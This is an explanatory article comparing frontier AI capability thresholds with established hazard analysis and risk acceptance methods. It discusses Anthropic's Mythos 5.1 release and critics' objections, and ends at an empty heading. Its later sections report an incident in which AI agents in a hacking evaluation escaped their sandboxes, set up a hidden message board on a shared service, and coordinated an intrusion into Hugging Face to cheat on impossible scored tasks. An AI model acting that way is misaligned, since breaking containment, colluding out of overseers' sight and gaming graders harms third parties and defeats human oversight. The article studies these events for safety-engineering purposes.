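# Dangerous-Capability Tests as a Substitute for Hazard Analysis and Risk Acceptance Criteria

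## How capability thresholds came to govern AI releases, and the engineers' objection

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses severe risks from its models and what safeguards it applies. Most of these policies are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, for instance in biology or hacking, at which the company promises stronger safeguards or a halt. The company checks whether a model has reached a threshold by running capability evaluations, which test what the model can do or can help a person do.

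Engineers who assess the safety of aircraft or nuclear reactors estimate how likely a system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, then compare that estimate with a limit on tolerable risk set in advance. Some of them argue that a capability evaluation provides neither the estimate nor the limit, and that AI companies are therefore releasing models without a risk assessment in the usual sense.

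### One model through a framework

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, gives enough detail to follow a single release from start to finish. (In November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor, which comes in the same two forms.)

Anthropic starts by choosing threats. It names two in chemistry and biology and sets a threshold for each. A model reaches the first threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy a known kind of weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whose knowledge is currently the main barrier, so that a well-resourced team would no longer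 need to recruit one.

In the tests, biologists and chemists tried to develop catastrophic scenarios using an earlier version of the model without its trained refusals. They scored its uplift, meaning how much the model increases a person's ability to do harm, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that a world-leading expert could give). The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' submissions from the generalists'.

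Anthropic also ran automated tests with set thresholds. On two long virology tasks, it treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On virology questions with images, the threshold is the human experts' average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. Another test covered evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders. The model met every criterion for one of ten pathogens, but even the "low concern" level requires meeting them for all ten.

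Comparing these results with the thresholds takes judgement, because the definition of CB-1 doesn't include figures such as 0.80 or 0.221. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed CB-1 and, though not fully confident that it had, treated the threshold as crossed as a precaution. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

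After the CB-1 finding, Anthropic applied several safeguards. Classifiers monitor exchanges in real time, the company controls exemptions from them, a bounty programme rewards reports of ways around the protections, and security measures protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic also restricted access to some dual-use research biology, even though it had found the model to be below CB-2, so the threshold was not the only factor in the decision. It then released two versions of the model, Claude Fable 5.1 for everybody, with the safeguards on, and Mythos 5.1 for vetted organisations, with looser safeguards. With these measures in place, it described the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons as "low, but still not negligible".

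That last phrase is a statement about risk, and the fact that Anthropic makes one matters to the dispute. But the statement is qualitative and comes at the end, after the safeguards have already been chosen based on a finding about the model's capabilities.

### Where the practice came from

The idea is only a few years old. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that advanced models needed special rules because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, deployed models are hard to protect from misuse, and models spread quickly. The twenty-four authors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, academics and policy researchers. They proposed that developers carry out risk assessments "informed by evaluations of dangerous capabilities" and base decisions about whether and how to deploy a model on the assessed risk. In that scheme, the capability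 test is one piece of evidence among others. They admitted that they did not know where to draw the line for a "sufficiently dangerous" capability.

Companies began setting capability thresholds in 2023. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI dates its first Preparedness Framework to December. Under the original version of its framework, OpenAI scored each model in several categories of risk. It would deploy a model only if the score was "medium" or lower once mitigations were in place, and would continue developing it only if the score was "high" or lower. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks, with thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they could mitigate it.

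The frameworks have kept changing since, and regulators now take an interest in them. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document explaining how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company has also reduced its scale to two thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at "High" could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one at "Critical" could create unprecedented pathways. OpenAI has since announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a new model, after placing earlier ones at High. Anthropic revised two of its thresholds, on automated AI research and on novel weapons, before Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August.

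### The five stages of risk management

Other industries had a procedure for managing risk long before AI developers adopted capability thresholds, and two documents outline it. ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, is a general standard for managing risk in any organisation. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which the same body wrote with the International Electrotechnical Commission, is narrower and covers safety, meaning the prevention of harm to people, property and the environment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) combines the two into five stages, but cautions that standards divide the work differently. The table compares these stages with the chemical and biological part of the Mythos 5.1 release.

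| Stage | Established risk management | The Mythos 5.1 release |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Scope, objectives, and criteria for how much risk is acceptable | Two capability thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2 |
| Identification | Sources of harm, the events that could follow, existing controls, consequences | Two threats: known weapons and new ones |
| Analysis | The likelihood and severity of the harm | Expert ratings and test scores for the model's ability |
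| Evaluation | Comparison of the estimated risk with the criteria | Comparison of the model's ability with the thresholds |
| Mitigation | Measures to reduce the risk, then a fresh assessment, repeated until the risk is acceptable | Classifiers, access controls and security, then a verbal judgement of the risk that remains |

The word "evaluation" in the table can be misleading because AI researchers use it for the test itself, which belongs under analysis. In risk management, it means the later step of comparing a result with a criterion.

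The right-hand column is also a little unfair to Anthropic, which publishes periodic risk reports that discuss threats, capabilities and safeguards together. Still, more documentation would not remove the difference between the two columns. An engineer following the standards estimates a risk and compares it with a limit on risk. An AI developer compares a model's abilities with a capability threshold, and can do so without anybody having said how likely a catastrophe is or how many people it would kill.

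### The objection

No single author states the engineers' objection in full. Put together from several papers, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A capability is not a hazard (a potential source of harm), and it is not a risk (the probability of harm combined with its severity).
2. A capability test gives no estimate of how severe a harm would be, how many people or systems would be exposed to it, or how likely it is.
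3. Developers state no acceptable level of risk against which anyone could compare such an estimate.
4. Nobody can trace the capability thresholds back to an acceptable level of risk.

Therefore a capability test cannot stand in for a risk assessment.

The argument identifies two gaps, the lack of a risk estimate and the lack of a limit on acceptable risk, and a critic who loses the argument over one can still rely on the other. Suppose a developer announced that it would tolerate at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of a mass-casualty attack with its model's help. A score of 0.81 on a virology task would not show whether the model met that limit. If the developer instead knew the yearly chance exactly but had set no limit, it still could not say whether the chance was small enough. The premise about traceability is less independent, because a threshold cannot be traced to an acceptable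 risk that the company has not stated. It adds a separate objection only once a company does state one and has to explain why its pass mark is 0.80 and not 0.70.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the sharpest version of the engineers' objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, and argue from the tradition of safety engineering in nuclear power and defence. They accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", by which they mean keeping the engineers' vocabulary while changing what the words refer to. They argue that capability evaluations cover how people might broadly misuse a model, or what the model might set out to do by itself, and that neither is a hazard of a particular system in a particular setting. For an engineer, a system is safe or unsafe only in a particular setting. They compare this with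 aviation, where the authorities approve a particular aircraft design under specific airworthiness requirements and have no standard procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle.

Khlaaf and Myers West object on political as well as technical grounds to how AI companies set acceptable risk. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that in a democracy technologists should only quantify risk, and society should decide how much to accept. They write that no legislature or international body has yet made that decision for AI, and that companies have meanwhile been making it themselves. The companies promise, for example, not to cause "large-scale catastrophe," without giving a number or defining catastrophe.

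Their complaint about traceability is clearest in their discussion of safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers first derive a target from the tolerable risk, then write the safety case to show that the system meets it. Google DeepMind's framework, as Khlaaf and Myers West quote it, reverses this order by having a robustness target "set based on a safety case".

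Most of the paper is about military uses of AI, which affects how well its argument applies to other systems. A tool that helps soldiers select targets has a known user, task and place of use, so its makers could in principle meet the demand to assess it in context. A general chatbot open to the public has no single user, task or place of use, which makes the demand much harder to meet, though not obviously less reasonable. Khlaaf and Myers West also concede that bringing systematic safety thinking into capability evaluations can be constructive, but they object to using the evaluations as a replacement.

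Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) are more conciliatory in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They belong to a centre for safe AI systems at the University of York, where Habli works on safety assurance and Morgan is in the law school. They write about safety cases for frontier AI, not capability thresholds as such, so the four premises should not all be attributed to them. They object to basing a claim of safety on tests of the finished model. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

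Feakins and colleagues nonetheless suggest that the capability levels of Anthropic and Google DeepMind could play a part similar to that of safety integrity levels in their own field, if industry standards backed them. A safety integrity level is a grade that fixes how much a protective system must reduce a risk. The similarity is real, but an engineer sets a safety integrity level only after a risk assessment has established how much reduction is needed, and the stricter critics find that step missing from capability thresholds. Khlaaf and Myers West also hold to the first premise more strictly than Feakins and colleagues, whose worked example lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as a "hazardous event", although the premise forbids equating the two. The critics therefore disagree about what a capability is.

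Some support comes from people who are not especially critical of the companies. A review by Ziosi and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford and with twenty-nine authors, finds that developers' thresholds use capabilities as "a proxy for risk" and do not directly express the likelihood and severity of harm. According to the review, when a framework links a threshold to a scenario of harm, it mostly captures whether the harm is possible and often leaves out circumstances such as who the attackers are. This makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate. The review is good evidence for the second premise and some evidence for the third. It is weaker support for the conclusion, because a proxy may be good or bad, and the review also points to recent work that tries to improve capability thresholds by tying them to scenarios and quantified risk tiers.

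The second premise also applies only to the test, and a framework can contain more than tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, commits the company to evaluating how likely severe harms are in actual deployment, given its safeguards. The premise does not establish whether a company carries out such a commitment in a form that an engineer would recognise.

Developers and some governance researchers reply that nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of an AI-enabled catastrophe, because there is little or no record of such events. They argue that testers can already observe what a model is able to do, so a capability threshold is a workable proxy that puts safeguards in place before harm occurs.

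## Capability, hazard, harm and risk

The objection's first premise is that a capability is neither a hazard nor a risk. Whether this is true depends on how the terms are defined. Safety engineers take their definitions largely from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51. Khlaaf and Myers West borrow their own definition of safety from it, so it is fair to hold the critics to its terms. The table gives the main ones, illustrated with a bottle of bleach in a family kitchen.

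| Term | Meaning in Guide 51 | The bottle of bleach |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment | A child's burned throat |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The bleach |
| Hazardous situation | A circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard | The bottle stands within the child's reach |
| Hazardous event | An event that can cause harm | The child drinks from it |
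| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | How likely a burn is, and how bad it would be |

According to ISO/IEC, the probability of harm depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anybody can avoid or limit the harm. A childproof cap on a bottle of bleach lowers this probability, and so the risk, but the hazard remains because the bleach is just as corrosive.

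### What a model can do, tends to do and has access to

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines an AI system's capabilities as the things it can do and how well it can do them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adds a condition from philosophy, that the system would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may therefore still have the capability to help make one.

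Khlaaf and Myers West warn in a footnote that systems engineers use "capability" differently, to mean the ability to carry out a particular course of action under stated requirements. Such a capability starts as something a customer wants, such as a radar's ability to track a certain number of aircraft, and the engineer worries that the finished system will lack it. With a chatbot's ability to troubleshoot virus cultures, the worry is that the model has it. Nobody need have asked for this ability, and the developer discovers it by testing.

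A capability also differs from a propensity, which is what a system tends to do. In the usual statistical model of capability, a system has an ability θ, a task has a difficulty b, and the probability of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b)), so more ability always raises it. This model doesn't suit a tendency such as caution, because a system can have too much or too little of it for a given task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore introduces a "bilogistic" model, which includes the usual one as a special case. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to more traits and assigns each task a lower and an upper bound on the tendency that suits it.

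The earlier of the two papers measured four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these propensities led to predictable differences in performance. This is good evidence that propensity is separate from capability, but because none of the four is a tendency to deceive or to seek power, it is of little use in judging how dangerous any model is.

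Affordances are the kinds of access that let a system act, such as an internet connection or permission to run code. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of a system that has the capability to send email but can't use it without access to email infrastructure.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can sign, lists capabilities, propensities and affordances separately as potential sources of large-scale or "systemic" risk. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether the authorities designate it as posing systemic risk. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' own frameworks concentrate on capabilities and propensities, and treat affordances and the deployment setting less systematically.

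### Three cases

Suppose a model can guide a biology graduate through producing a known pathogen. Three vetted researchers use one copy on an offline computer in a locked room. The developer posts another copy online as downloadable weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone with suitable hardware run the model. A capability evaluation would give both copies the same score, and the worst imaginable outcome is also the same.

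Harm is much more likely with the downloadable copy. Far more people can question it, and some of them may want to hurt others. They can also strip out the model's trained refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies once it notices a problem. Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach" and also depend on release strategies and the potential to remove guardrails. Some risk remains with the locked room, since one of the three researchers could carry a copy out.

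The same model weights also give some downloaders more power than others. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares each actor's existing money, expertise, materials and equipment to a partly built ladder, to which AI adds rungs. A novice may still be far from a weapon even with all the help the model can give, while a well-equipped laboratory may have lacked only the rungs that the model supplies.

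In the second case, a weak, old chatbot that would fail any virology test tells a parent to give a child ten times the correct dose of a painkiller. The parent does so, and the child is harmed. No dangerous capability played any part. The model was unreliable, and perhaps tended to answer when it didn't know. Under the AI Act this couldn't count as a systemic risk, however many parents received the same advice, because the Act reserves that term for risks specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Frontier safety frameworks deal with severe risks, so they deliberately leave out such accidents. But a developer whose model stayed below every capability threshold could not conclude from this that its product was safe.

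The hazard in this case is surprisingly hard to identify. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, gives incorrect information as an example of a hazard. Johner Institute's *hazard and hazardous situation*, a consultancy's guide to the standard, objects that information can't injure anyone directly and is only a link in a chain of causes. On that view, the hazard is the painkiller. Many companies adopt a narrower definition of hazard for this reason. People who work with a settled standard have therefore run into much the same difficulty as those trying to classify an AI model's knowledge, so the difficulty isn't simply a result of AI researchers neglecting the engineering literature.

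In the third case, suppose an agent, a model that carries out actions by itself, is expert at hacking. Its developer runs it on an empty machine with no connection to anything it could damage. The risk here depends on the model's access to the world, rather than on people's access to the model as in the first case. Because nothing is exposed to the hazard, there is no hazardous situation, and the risk should be close to zero.

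It stays there only while the isolation holds. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment. According to CSIS, they exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gained internet access and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. *The Loss of Control Playbook* raises a similar concern that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access.

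Capability and affordance are not fully separate, because skill at hacking or manipulation can increase a model's access. A test of that skill is therefore also some evidence about future exposure. Skill in biology doesn't have this effect, since knowing how to grow a virus doesn't give a model network access. The critics' premise is therefore better supported for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, though even a high score on a hacking test doesn't measure what the model could reach or what would happen next.

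### Can a capability be a hazard?

The cases show that a capability is not a risk. The same capability came with two very different risks, and in the drug example harm occurred without any dangerous capability. It is harder to say whether a capability can be a hazard, and the engineers disagree about it.

Khlaaf and Myers West distinguish dangerous-capability evaluations from hazard analysis. They argue that evaluations deal with intent, either the users' or the system's own, whereas engineers start from a specified purpose and look for ways a system built for it could hurt somebody. But they also write that safety includes preventing undesirable effects "due to the system intent itself", which leaves room for a hazard that involves no malfunction.

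Guide 51 defines a hazard even more broadly, as a potential source of harm. The definition doesn't require a fault or a particular setting, so bleach is a hazard even when it works as its manufacturer intended. On a plain reading, a model's ability to help someone make a weapon is also a hazard.

One reason to hesitate is that most harms from such an ability would be deliberate. Guide 51 covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which it ties to "readily predictable human behaviour", and the users it mentions are the elderly, children and people with disabilities. Its wording doesn't exclude terrorists, but the drafters seem to have been thinking of toddlers who find poison rather than people who use it on others. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate domains.

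The other reason is that stricter definitions exist. Ziosi and colleagues use ISO's general vocabulary of risk, in which a "risk source" is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. The narrower term "hazard" means an inherent property, condition or state that can cause harm if something activates it, such as high voltage or a pathogen. They discuss model capabilities as risk sources but do not call them hazards. That seems the better fit because, unlike a live wire, which injures whoever touches it, instructions for growing a virus injure nobody until a person with materials, skill and a motive acts on them.

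*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies an even narrower definition. STPA is a method for finding hazards in complex systems, and its handbook defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under particular worst-case circumstances. The paper's first example is an AI agent that "transmits sensitive data to external entities"; the ability to transmit the data would not be enough. By the same reasoning, the hazard would be a model giving somebody with a laboratory working instructions for culturing a pathogen, rather than a model that is merely able to explain how.

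Feakins and colleagues go furthest the other way by calling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities a hazardous event. The label doesn't fit the definition they quote from Guide 51, because a capability exists whether or not anything happens.

Their own example of risk reduction suggests that the event to prevent is a harmful answer, and that the capability is at most the hazard behind it. In the example, a model acquires CBRN knowledge from training data that is too large for developers to remove all of that knowledge. They propose training the model on human feedback and, because that is imperfect, adding deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. These measures don't remove the knowledge, but they make the model less likely to give a harmful answer to a harmful request.

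They also suggest that Guide 51's "hazardous event" is analogous to what AI safety researchers call a threat model. This analogy is closer, though a threat model usually covers more than one event and describes who might cause harm with a model, and how. The STPA paper uses threat modelling to generate its list of hazards, and the EU code uses the term "risk modelling" for working out how a risk could materialise. Whatever terms it uses, a developer with a good threat model has much of the information that a capability finding alone lacks.

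Other sources use these terms more loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which the chipmaker NVIDIA lists the "hazards" that frontier models may have the capacity to present. The entries in the list, such as cyber offence, are then described as "risks". The *International AI Safety Report* defines a hazard as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm. A capability would not count under that definition, because it is neither an event nor an activity. In *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, hazards are categories of dangerous content in a chatbot's responses, though MLCommons states that it did not develop these categories to assess the risk of actual harm.

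Some of the disagreement disappears when the description of a capability includes who would use it and for what. CSIS argues that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Anthropic's CB-1 threshold provides some of this context by specifying a kind of user and a kind of weapon. That is more than Khlaaf and Myers West give such thresholds credit for, but much less than an engineer would know about a particular aircraft.

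The premise is therefore too strong, because Guide 51 defines a hazard broadly enough to include a capability, particularly one that a developer has tied to an actor and an outcome. The critics can concede this with little damage to their argument. ISO/IEC assumes that all products and systems include hazards, so calling a capability a hazard only adds it to the list of things to assess. Hazard analysis is still needed to find out who is exposed to it, how likely the harmful event is and how bad the result would be.

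Classifying a capability as a hazard is useful in practice because Guide 51 ranks the ways of dealing with a hazard. Designers should first try to remove it or reduce the risk through the design itself, then add guards and protective devices, and rely on information for users last. For a biology-capable model, keeping dangerous material out of the training data would belong to the first group, classifiers that block harmful exchanges to the second, and a usage policy to the third. Guards rank below design changes because even well-designed guards can fail and people can get around them, which is also true for AI. A developer that treats the capability as a hazard therefore has to explain why it relies on classifiers instead of removing the capability. There may be a good reason, such as vaccine researchers needing the same knowledge.

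### Whether a hazard has a minimum size

Feakins and colleagues regard goal misspecification, where developers give a system an objective that differs from what they want, as a well-established hazard. But an influential paper on AI safety cases by Clymer and colleagues deals only with catastrophes, which it describes in terms of "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Feakins and colleagues ask whether a misspecified goal becomes a hazardous event only when it causes damage on that scale, when somebody could foresee a certain number of deaths, or only when a superintelligent system is scheming against its developers, and they ask who decides this.

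Guide 51 sets no minimum severity for harm or hazard, so its definitions cover small injuries as well as disasters. Severity enters only with the definition of risk, and any cut-off belongs to the later decision about how much risk to tolerate. If a stock-ordering system has the wrong objective and costs a shop £200, the objective was a hazard of low severity under the guide. Ziosi and colleagues give misspecified objectives as an example of a risk source that is not a hazard, but their classification doesn't depend on the amount of damage either.

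A developer can still choose to study only catastrophes, provided it presents this as a choice about scope, not a finding that smaller problems are harmless. The drawback is that small incidents can have the same causes as large ones. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, the Hugging Face intrusion had a precursor some weeks earlier. OpenAI had accidentally set impossible tasks for models in training, and the models used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. The company discovered this after it caused an outage, patched the immediate vulnerability and resumed training. Within days, agents had recreated the communication channel, which they later used in the attack. A developer that counted misspecified goals as hazards only above Clymer and colleagues' figure would have had no reason to put that outage on its list.

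## Hazard analysis: severity, exposure and likelihood

A developer that lists hacking skill as a hazard still has to work out whom it could hurt, how often the conditions for harm arise and how bad the harm would be. Engineers call this work hazard analysis, and the second premise of their objection is that a capability test does none of it. They have been writing down the methods of hazard analysis for decades, so we can check fairly precisely what it would add.

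### Drawing a boundary and listing events

An analyst first decides what counts as part of the system. One example is lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, analysed a generic version of it using ISO 26262, the international standard on the safety of cars' electronics. The system includes the camera, software and steering motor, but not the road. Whether to include the driver is harder to decide, because people who expect the car to steer may stop watching the road.

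A hazard analysis can miss hazards if the system's boundary is badly drawn. Ziosi and colleagues point out that AI products often combine parts from several companies and that there is no standard way to list these dependencies, so the places where the parts meet become blind spots.

The analyst then lists hazardous events by pairing each thing the system could do wrong with the situations where it would hurt somebody. A sudden swerve can kill on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic but does little damage at walking pace in an empty car park.

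The order of the remaining steps varies. Under ISO 26262, the analyst rates each event and sets a safety goal for it before the search for causes begins. One such goal might be that the system must never steer the car out of its lane against the driver's wishes. Other methods start with causes. Either way, the results go into a hazard log, a running record of the hazards and what must be done about each. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers are already fairly well placed to keep one because they publish test results and system cards.

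### Four ways of finding causes

Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event, such as a car leaving its lane, and works backwards to the possible causes. The analyst links these causes with "or" and "and". A misread lane marking might be enough by itself, while a failed steering motor might matter only if the warning to the driver fails too. The analyst can also use the parts' failure rates to calculate probabilities. For example, if the motor fails on one trip in 10,000 and the warning on one in 100, and the two failures are independent, both happen on one trip in a million.

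Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces the effects through the system. For the camera, one entry might be a dirty lens, which causes the system to miss a lane marking and the car to drift.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team looks for ways a system could depart from its designers' intent, using guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less". For a car's steering force, the departures would be no steering, too much steering and too little steering. The team then discusses the causes and consequences of each departure.

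In STPA, the analyst first draws a diagram of control, showing who or what gives instructions to what, and what feedback comes back. For each instruction, the analyst asks whether it could cause a hazard if it isn't given, is given when it shouldn't be, comes at the wrong time, or lasts for the wrong length of time. Suppose the lane-centring software correctly detects that the markings aren't visible and hands the steering back to the driver half a second before a bend. The car leaves the road even though the camera, software and motor have all worked as designed.

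Nancy Leveson invented STPA for such cases. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) credits her with the insight that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, whereas fault trees and FMEA look for broken components. The drawback of STPA is that it doesn't produce probabilities. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to systems that learn by trial and error, describes it as a worst-case method.

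### How the car standard grades a fault

ISO 26262 rates a hazardous event on three factors. The scale for each factor includes a zero class for cases too slight or too rare to need a grade.

| Factor | Lowest class above zero | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S1: light or moderate injuries | S3: injuries that people may not survive |
| Exposure | E1: a situation most drivers meet less than once a year | E4: a situation they meet on almost every drive, or for more than 10% of driving time |
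| Controllability | C1: at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm | C3: fewer than 90% could |

The three classes determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. The standard sets this out in a table, but adding the three class numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

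Suppose a fault makes the car swerve into oncoming traffic. People may die (S3), drivers meet oncoming traffic on almost every trip (E4), and few could correct the steering in time (C3). The total is 10, so the grade is ASIL D. Now suppose the fault can cause a crash only on ice, and that drivers spend less than 1% of their time on icy roads. Exposure falls to E2, which lowers the total to 8 and the grade to ASIL B.

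The fault and the worst outcome are the same in both cases. A bench test of how hard the motor can turn the wheels, the closest thing here to a capability evaluation, would also give the same reading.

The analyst assumes that the software will malfunction and rates what would follow, so the grade doesn't depend on how often malfunctions happen. A higher grade requires stricter development methods. Car makers usually can't estimate the failure rate of new software, but they still complete this part of the analysis. AI developers could do so too, even if, as they tell the engineers, nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

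*MIL-STD-882E*, the US military's standard for system safety, sorts severity into four categories, from catastrophic to negligible, and probability into six levels, from frequent to eliminated. A matrix converts each pair into a risk level. A catastrophic event carries a high risk if it is occasional, a serious risk if it is remote and a medium risk if it is improbable. The risk falls below medium only if the hazard is eliminated. The standard doesn't require numbers for the probability levels. For software, where failure records rarely help, it has analysts consider how much control the software has over the dangerous function.

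An AI developer couldn't copy either scheme unchanged. In both, the top severity class starts at a single death, so an accident that kills one person and an attack that kills a million would get the same severity rating. ISO 26262 also measures exposure for a typical driver, regardless of how many cars are on the road, but the risk from an AI model can depend heavily on how many copies are running at once.

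### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, mentioned earlier as a case of failed isolation, began while OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. According to its technical report, most of the activity came from a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

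The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them away from the internet and from one another. But they shared one internal service, from which they could install software. As early as May, agents in training runs had begun to leave notes for each other there. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who investigated linked it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the board. They advised that the run did not need to stop.

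The outage came more than five weeks after the first sighting, although CSIS's timeline treats it as the moment of discovery. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board a day later.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They had already worked out the answers by cheating, but wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check how. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

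OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online than Wijk and colleagues do. Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand transcripts but only six days on OpenAI's premises, and they left much of the reading to AI tools they describe as often unreliable. The difference between the two accounts matters little for a hazard analysis, since in both, agents kept working on tasks they couldn't do.

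The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

### A hazard table for the test environment

An analyst looking at these tests would draw the boundary around the models, tasks, sandboxes, shared services, monitors and the staff who can stop a run. Other companies' systems lie outside it and are among the things that could be harmed. The table sketches a few possible first entries, using the car standard's three questions without its numerical classes.

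| Hazardous event | Cause to look for | Severity | Exposure | Chance of limiting the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reaches the internet | A service inside the sandbox that has its own connection | High, because outside systems come within reach | Every run that offers the service | Good if an alert stops the run, poor if nobody is watching |
| Agents meant to work alone pool their efforts | Storage or services that they share | Low in itself, but other events become likelier | Every run with many agents at once | Good if a monitor reads what they write |
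| An agent turns to forbidden methods | A task with no solution, and no reward for giving up | Depends on what the agent can reach | Every unsolvable task | Good if staff remove such tasks or reward agents for stopping |
| Staff let a run continue after a warning | Nobody knows who has to decide, or what the warning means | That of whatever the agents do next | Every alert | Good if a named person must stop the run when in doubt |

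OpenAI could have filled in some of the exposure column from its own records. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models. A driving situation that common would fall in the car standard's highest exposure class. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a task from that group was roughly 47 times as likely to be discussed as one outside it.

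The likelihood also depends on the number of agents, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. If each had only a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way to contact the others, the chance that at least one of 30,000 independent agents would succeed is 1 − 0.9999^30,000, or about 95%. An evaluator who had tested a single agent a few hundred times would probably not have seen it succeed. Once one agent has left a message where the others can read it, they no longer need to find the way themselves.

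Likelihood also depends on the setting. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would try to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the system prompt and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. This is probably the best evidence so far for the engineers' second premise. A test of the model's maximum capability would not have revealed the difference, because the system prompt and software changed what the model tended to do.

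A capability threshold for release would have captured the important fact that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws, but not the shared service, the unsolvable tasks or the uncertainty about who should stop a run. A test's result also cannot determine the safeguards for that test, because the test has to come first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accepts part of this criticism, acknowledging that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and that the company needs an approach extending beyond its current Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the framework dates from 2023.

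### How much anyone could have foreseen

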